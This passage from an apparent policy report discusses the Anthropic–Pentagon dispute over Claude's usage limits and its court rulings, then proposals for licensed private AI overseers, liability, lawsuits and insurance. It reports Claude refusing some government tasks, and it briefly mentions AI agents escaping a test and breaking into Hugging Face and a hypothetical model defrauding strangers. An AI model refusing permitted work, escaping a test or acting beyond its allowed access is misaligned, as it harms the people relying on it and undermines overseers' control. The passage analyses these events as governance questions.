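The announcements still worried customers whose work had nothing to do with defence. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

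Anthropic nevertheless grew quickly in 2026. Its growth is weak evidence of how much harm the measures would have done, because the California court suspended most of them on 26 March. The remaining designation covers only Pentagon work.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin did not believe the government's argument that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing concern, and officials had raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute reached the press.

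The officials' words were strong evidence of their motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The four-page memo justifying the designation listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Michael wrote that memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model, which would be odd if it feared sabotage.

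Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that the company did not fit the legal definition. Section 3252 concerns covert attacks by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly asked for two contract terms. The government dropped the memo's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation once it was clear that the company had no access to the military's copies. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic.

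The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but prevented the government from punishing Anthropic more widely for the dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the court weighed what it saw as mainly financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict.

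The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relies on the words "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that this training counts as manipulation because it changes how the product works, and that the law does not require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions".

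The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and the argument over the operation abroad had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

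The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The California ruling describes one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The majority's concern about future models is more serious. Anthropic cannot change a model the military already has, but it could train the next one to refuse surveillance work even if the contract allowed it. The Pentagon tests each model before using it but might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations.

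But any company that trains an AI model could do the same. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read the law far too broadly. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she wrote that a contractor would now have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She argued that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

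The wording of the laws allows both rulings, because an honest supplier can be "any person" without being "an adversary". The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin and Katsas considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

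In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. The court does not appear to have decided yet, so Pentagon contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the department.

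### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a note to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He apologised for the note's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said that even OpenAI had later called its deal announcement confusing.

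Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI and other companies that signed after it presumably accepted "any lawful use". A safety layer might still make a model refuse some requests. If so, the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could also cover OpenAI in any future dispute with the Pentagon.

Google once set itself broader limits than Anthropic's. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) recounts that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and asked for a policy against ever building "warfare technology". Google then publicly pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

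Google removed the pledge in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's dispute came to a head. Demis Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. He and another executive explained the pledge's removal by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Google needed no one's consent to drop its limits because it had only promised them to the public. Anthropic's limits were in a contract, so the Pentagon had to negotiate or find another supplier.

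Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Here the government penalized holding back, whereas a good safeguard in the invented race would penalize rushing. Another supplier that doubts its model is safe for some military use now has a strong reason to keep quiet.

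### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon holds that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a war or stop paying for it. The public did not choose Anthropic's executives, and the company's seven founders control a majority of the general shareholder vote. A supplier that refuses to support surveillance might later refuse to support the defence of an ally, for reasons that most citizens reject.

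Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, a system with parts from five suppliers might be usable only for purposes that all five accepted. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a critical supplier should keep control over lawful military uses.

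If the Pentagon wanted neither of the disputed uses, as Parnell said, it would have lost little by agreeing to rule them out. Its defenders can reply that someone would still have to interpret the ban during an operation, and that an officer unsure whether a drone counted as fully autonomous should not have to call Anthropic to find out.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell for a use it thinks dangerous. Companies often turn down work, and the government can buy from someone else. A manufacturer also knows how its product fails, and an unreliable weapon can kill the wrong people even if every order to use it is legal. The case for refusing is strongest where no law restricts a use, because "any lawful use" then sets no limit. A supplier that thinks the law has a serious gap should not have to help the government exploit it.

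This is less straightforward when there is only one supplier. In March 2026, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. A sudden refusal could have left troops without a tool they relied on. Anthropic largely answered this objection by offering to keep supplying Claude until the Pentagon had replaced it.

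Both principles allow the Pentagon to buy elsewhere and Anthropic to give up the contract, but neither justifies Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. The remaining designation is harder to judge, because the Pentagon could reasonably want its contractors to stop using Claude in Pentagon systems too. It seemed to Lin that the Pentagon could handle that under ordinary procurement rules, without calling Anthropic a security risk.

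A third view is that neither a contract nor an executive order should settle such questions. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that democracies "cannot outsource the defence of their values to private companies". She wants governments to require safety tests when they buy AI, and legislatures to prohibit mass surveillance outright.

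Legislation could satisfy both principles. If Congress barred agencies from buying Americans' personal records without a warrant, a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer allow it, and Anthropic would not need its own clause. Congress could also say how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, or when a human must approve an attack. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, and officers would have one set of rules to learn.

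Congress is slow, though, and it may choose rules that Anthropic considers dangerous. The company would then have a weaker argument for overriding the public's choice, but it could still decline the work. A statute would still have a large advantage over Anthropic's contract, because the contract could only stop the Pentagon from using Claude for surveillance, while a law would also cover the models the Pentagon buys from OpenAI and Google.

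## Licensed private overseers, lawsuits and insurance

A government can hold AI companies to safety rules without doing all the inspecting itself, either by licensing private organisations to oversee them or by letting people sue over the harm they cause. Both methods rely less on officials' technical knowledge than direct regulation does. By late 2026 several US states had passed laws on private overseers, and courts had begun to hear claims against AI companies.

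### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments cannot turn a broad aim such as safe AI into technical requirements fast enough. Companies can, but then they also decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters cannot remove a company's managers.

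They propose dividing the work between the government and private regulators. The government would set the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or as a general principle. Private regulators would work out how to achieve it and apply for a licence. Every company would then have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, though it could choose which one and switch later. The government could authorise these regulators to impose requirements and collect fines.

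Hadfield and Clark apply this approach to the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find weaknesses. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. One company might rely on biologists, and another might train AI models to find ways round the safeguards.

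AI companies would be tempted to hire the most lenient private regulator. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence, which is meant to leave regulators competing only on cost and efficiency. They think it would be easier for officials to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated.

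Frontier AI is a difficult case for this scheme because it has so few companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three clients cannot support a competitive market for regulators. A regulator with three clients would also lose a third of them if it offended one.

Results are also hard to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a strict regulator and a 1 per cent chance under a lenient one. Its chance of a clean record after ten years is about 95 per cent under the strict regulator and 90 per cent under the lenient one. Officials could not tell the two regulators apart by waiting for disasters. They would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that governments lack.

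Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still have to hire experts and pay for supervision. As a warning, they cite credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and which the law shielded from liability for their errors. They also cite the US aviation regulator, which had too little money to supervise Boeing properly before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

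### Oversight in return for legal protection

In April 2025 Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private oversight of AI. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set technical standards and audit AI companies once a year. A company that opted in and met the standards would get a safe harbour from tort claims (lawsuits over civil wrongs such as negligence) when users caused harm by misusing its models.

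If a customer used a certified company's model to defraud pensioners, for example, the pensioners could sue the customer but not the company. Ball compares this with telephone fraud, where victims cannot sue the phone company. A company would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The safe harbour also excludes harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball thought OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during a test and began defrauding strangers. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Ball's scheme would still have let Hugging Face sue OpenAI.

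Ball would discourage lenient overseers with a collective penalty. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax bodies. But the commission might hesitate to use this power. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the same body, revoking its licence over one company's misconduct would expose all three to lawsuits.

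| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the overseers? | The government | A government commission |
| Must companies use one? | Yes | No |
| Who pays the overseer? | The company | Presumably the company, since overseers compete partly on cost |
| What discourages leniency? | An overseer that misses the government's targets can lose its licence | Revoking a licence also removes protection from every company the overseer certified |
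| What comes closest by late 2026? | The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed | An early version of California's SB 813, and a bill in Ohio |

A company would opt in only if the legal protection outweighed the burden of oversight. A careless company that did not expect lawsuits would have little reason to join. Companies that joined would no longer be liable for ordinary carelessness in preventing misuse, even if a user killed thousands of people. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. That would make the scheme less attractive to companies but keep the threat of lawsuits for the worst harms.

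### What legislatures have tried

The system of licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, comes closest to regulatory markets. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier would assess whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make that kind of judgement. The bill would let officials set minimum requirements but leave much of the judgement to a private organisation that the company picks.

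An earlier draft, from June, gave the verifiers a liability shield, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reported. Credit-rating agencies had similar protection before 2008.

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began closer to Ball's proposal. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version under which certification might have protected developers from liability. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives them much less protection. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a company could show a jury that it had passed an audit and still lose.

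SB 813 lets a state agency designate qualified overseers but sets no target for how safe a model must be. Companies do not have to hire an overseer, but those that do can pay market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending overseers over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an auditing firm may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Newsom later moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria up to May 2027 and asked for advice on whether overseers should work inside frontier companies.

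Illinois enacted a law on 6 July 2026 that requires outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that month that no other US AI law required them. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including its requirement that they follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this.

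The Korea Times opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) pointed out that Illinois requires these audits but has no licence for the auditors and no board to discipline them. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written plan but have little experience of frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have the technical knowledge, but many already have research relationships with the companies. California will have state-approved overseers, but nobody has to hire them. Illinois could adopt California's state approval, and California could adopt Illinois's audit requirement.

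Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme in May. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers. An Ohio bill would give a company that submits to verification a legal presumption of reasonable care, according to Hadfield and Freedman in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Anyone suing the company would then have to prove that it had not taken reasonable care. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the bill's success.

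### How liability is meant to work

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens, but the prospect of paying can make the company act differently beforehand. In the invented race, each rushed release causes 8 in harm to outsiders. If courts always made the company pay that 8, a company that rushed while its rival waited would earn 2 (10 − 8) instead of the 5 it could earn by waiting. Both companies would wait, and no official would have to decide how much testing was enough.

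But victims do not always win. In the same example, rushing would still be profitable if the company expected to lose fewer than five cases in eight. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that it could have foreseen that kind of harm. If a hacker empties someone's bank account, the victim may never learn which AI model the hacker used.

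Liability also deters less when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance this year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that a $2 billion safeguard would halve that chance.

| Invented example | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm this year | 1% | 0.5% | |
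| Expected cost to the public | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected cost to the company | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The safeguard costs $2 billion and saves the public $5 billion. It saves the company only $0.5 billion, because the company cannot pay more than the $100 billion it has. The company would therefore do better to skip the safeguard, even if it knew that every victim would win in court.

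The company would have to be worth at least $400 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. Some AI companies are now worth much more. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May 2026, would save about $4.8 billion, so its shareholders should want the safeguard. Liability therefore deters the largest companies more than the usual version of the argument suggests. It would do less for the victims, because most of Anthropic's value depends on future profits, which would probably disappear after such a disaster. Liability also does little to prevent a catastrophe so large that no court would be left to hear the claims.

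Ball has more practical objections. Only about half the money awarded in US tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, even when another was more to blame. Most cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they give other companies little guidance on what counts as reasonable care.

### The cases so far

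The best-known cases over physical harm concern chatbots and suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how careful a chatbot company has to be.

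In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product. Under a safe harbour like Ball's, a certified company would be immune if the harm came from misuse but not if the product itself was at fault, so much would depend on whether courts accepted OpenAI's claim of misuse.

Authors won far more money in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. Those claims were unusually easy to bring because the authors could identify the books and copyright law sets damages for each work. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that sum in about eight days.

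Other plaintiffs want to change what the companies do. In its case over the Hugging Face break-in, California seeks a court order as well as penalties. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

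A court order to stop would work even if the possible harm far exceeded what the companies could pay. But the nonprofits have to persuade a judge to halt an industry over a disaster that has not happened. Since 2004, private parties suing under this California law have also had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The companies can argue that Congress, rather than a court, should make a decision this large. The company leaders' warnings that AI could be dangerous are awkward evidence for the companies, but they do not prove that a particular company is breaking the law.

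Courts are also slow. Meta reached a settlement over child safety in 2026, about five years after the Wall Street Journal published the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Dozens of states had sued Meta over harm to children in October 2023. ChatGPT did not exist when the research was published. A frontier company could release many generations of models before a court decided whether the first was safe enough.

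### What insurers will cover

Insurance could work faster than a lawsuit, because an insurer can charge a careless company more before anything goes wrong. Insurance helped make electricity safer when it was new. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago to test electrical equipment that was causing fires. Insurers had paid for many fires and could learn from them which products were dangerous, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable.

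Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

Others sell insurance for narrower failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool makes costly mistakes. Such a policy suits a business whose chatbot gives customers bad advice, but it would be of little use after an engineered epidemic.

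The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.03 per cent of the $1 trillion harm in the invented example.

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The warning is plausible, because all US property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of roughly $1 trillion at the end of 2024, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. It is not a forecast, though, since companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

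### Making liability work for catastrophes

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed several remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), including requiring AI companies to buy liability insurance. If the company in the invented example had to carry $300 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $3 billion without the safeguard and $1.5 billion with it. The $1.5 billion saved on the premium and the $0.5 billion saved on the company's own expected losses would together pay for the safeguard.

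This works only if an insurer can tell whether the safeguard halves the risk, and nobody sells $300 billion of cover. The nuclear industry offers a more modest model. Each US reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and after a large accident all reactor operators would contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give frontier companies a financial reason to care about one another's safety. But the law limits the nuclear industry's liability to roughly the size of the pool, so the public bears much of the risk of damage beyond that.

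Weil's most original remedy is to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for near misses. These are accidents that do limited harm but could easily have been much worse. The company could never pay for a catastrophe, but it can pay these damages, so courts can use them to charge it for the risk in advance. Suppose the safeguard also cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If courts awarded $30 billion for each one, the safeguard would save the company another $1.5 billion a year in expected damages, enough to make it worth buying.

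The US Supreme Court made awards on that scale very difficult in 2003, when it held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An accident that did $10 million of damage would therefore seldom lead to punitive damages above about $90 million. Heavy awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. This matters because the public learned of many of the 2026 break-ins from the companies' own disclosures. A law could reduce this problem by lowering the penalty for companies that report promptly.

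Strict liability would make a company pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful. Victims would win more often, because they would no longer have to prove carelessness against a company that holds nearly all the evidence. But the company in the example would still skip the safeguard, because strict liability does not increase the amount it can pay.

Ball warns that even ordinary negligence law could amount to strict liability for open models, because a company that keeps its model private can always take more care. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by applying strict liability only to a company's own tests and internal use. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation without proving that OpenAI was careless, but the award would have been small because the break-in did little damage.
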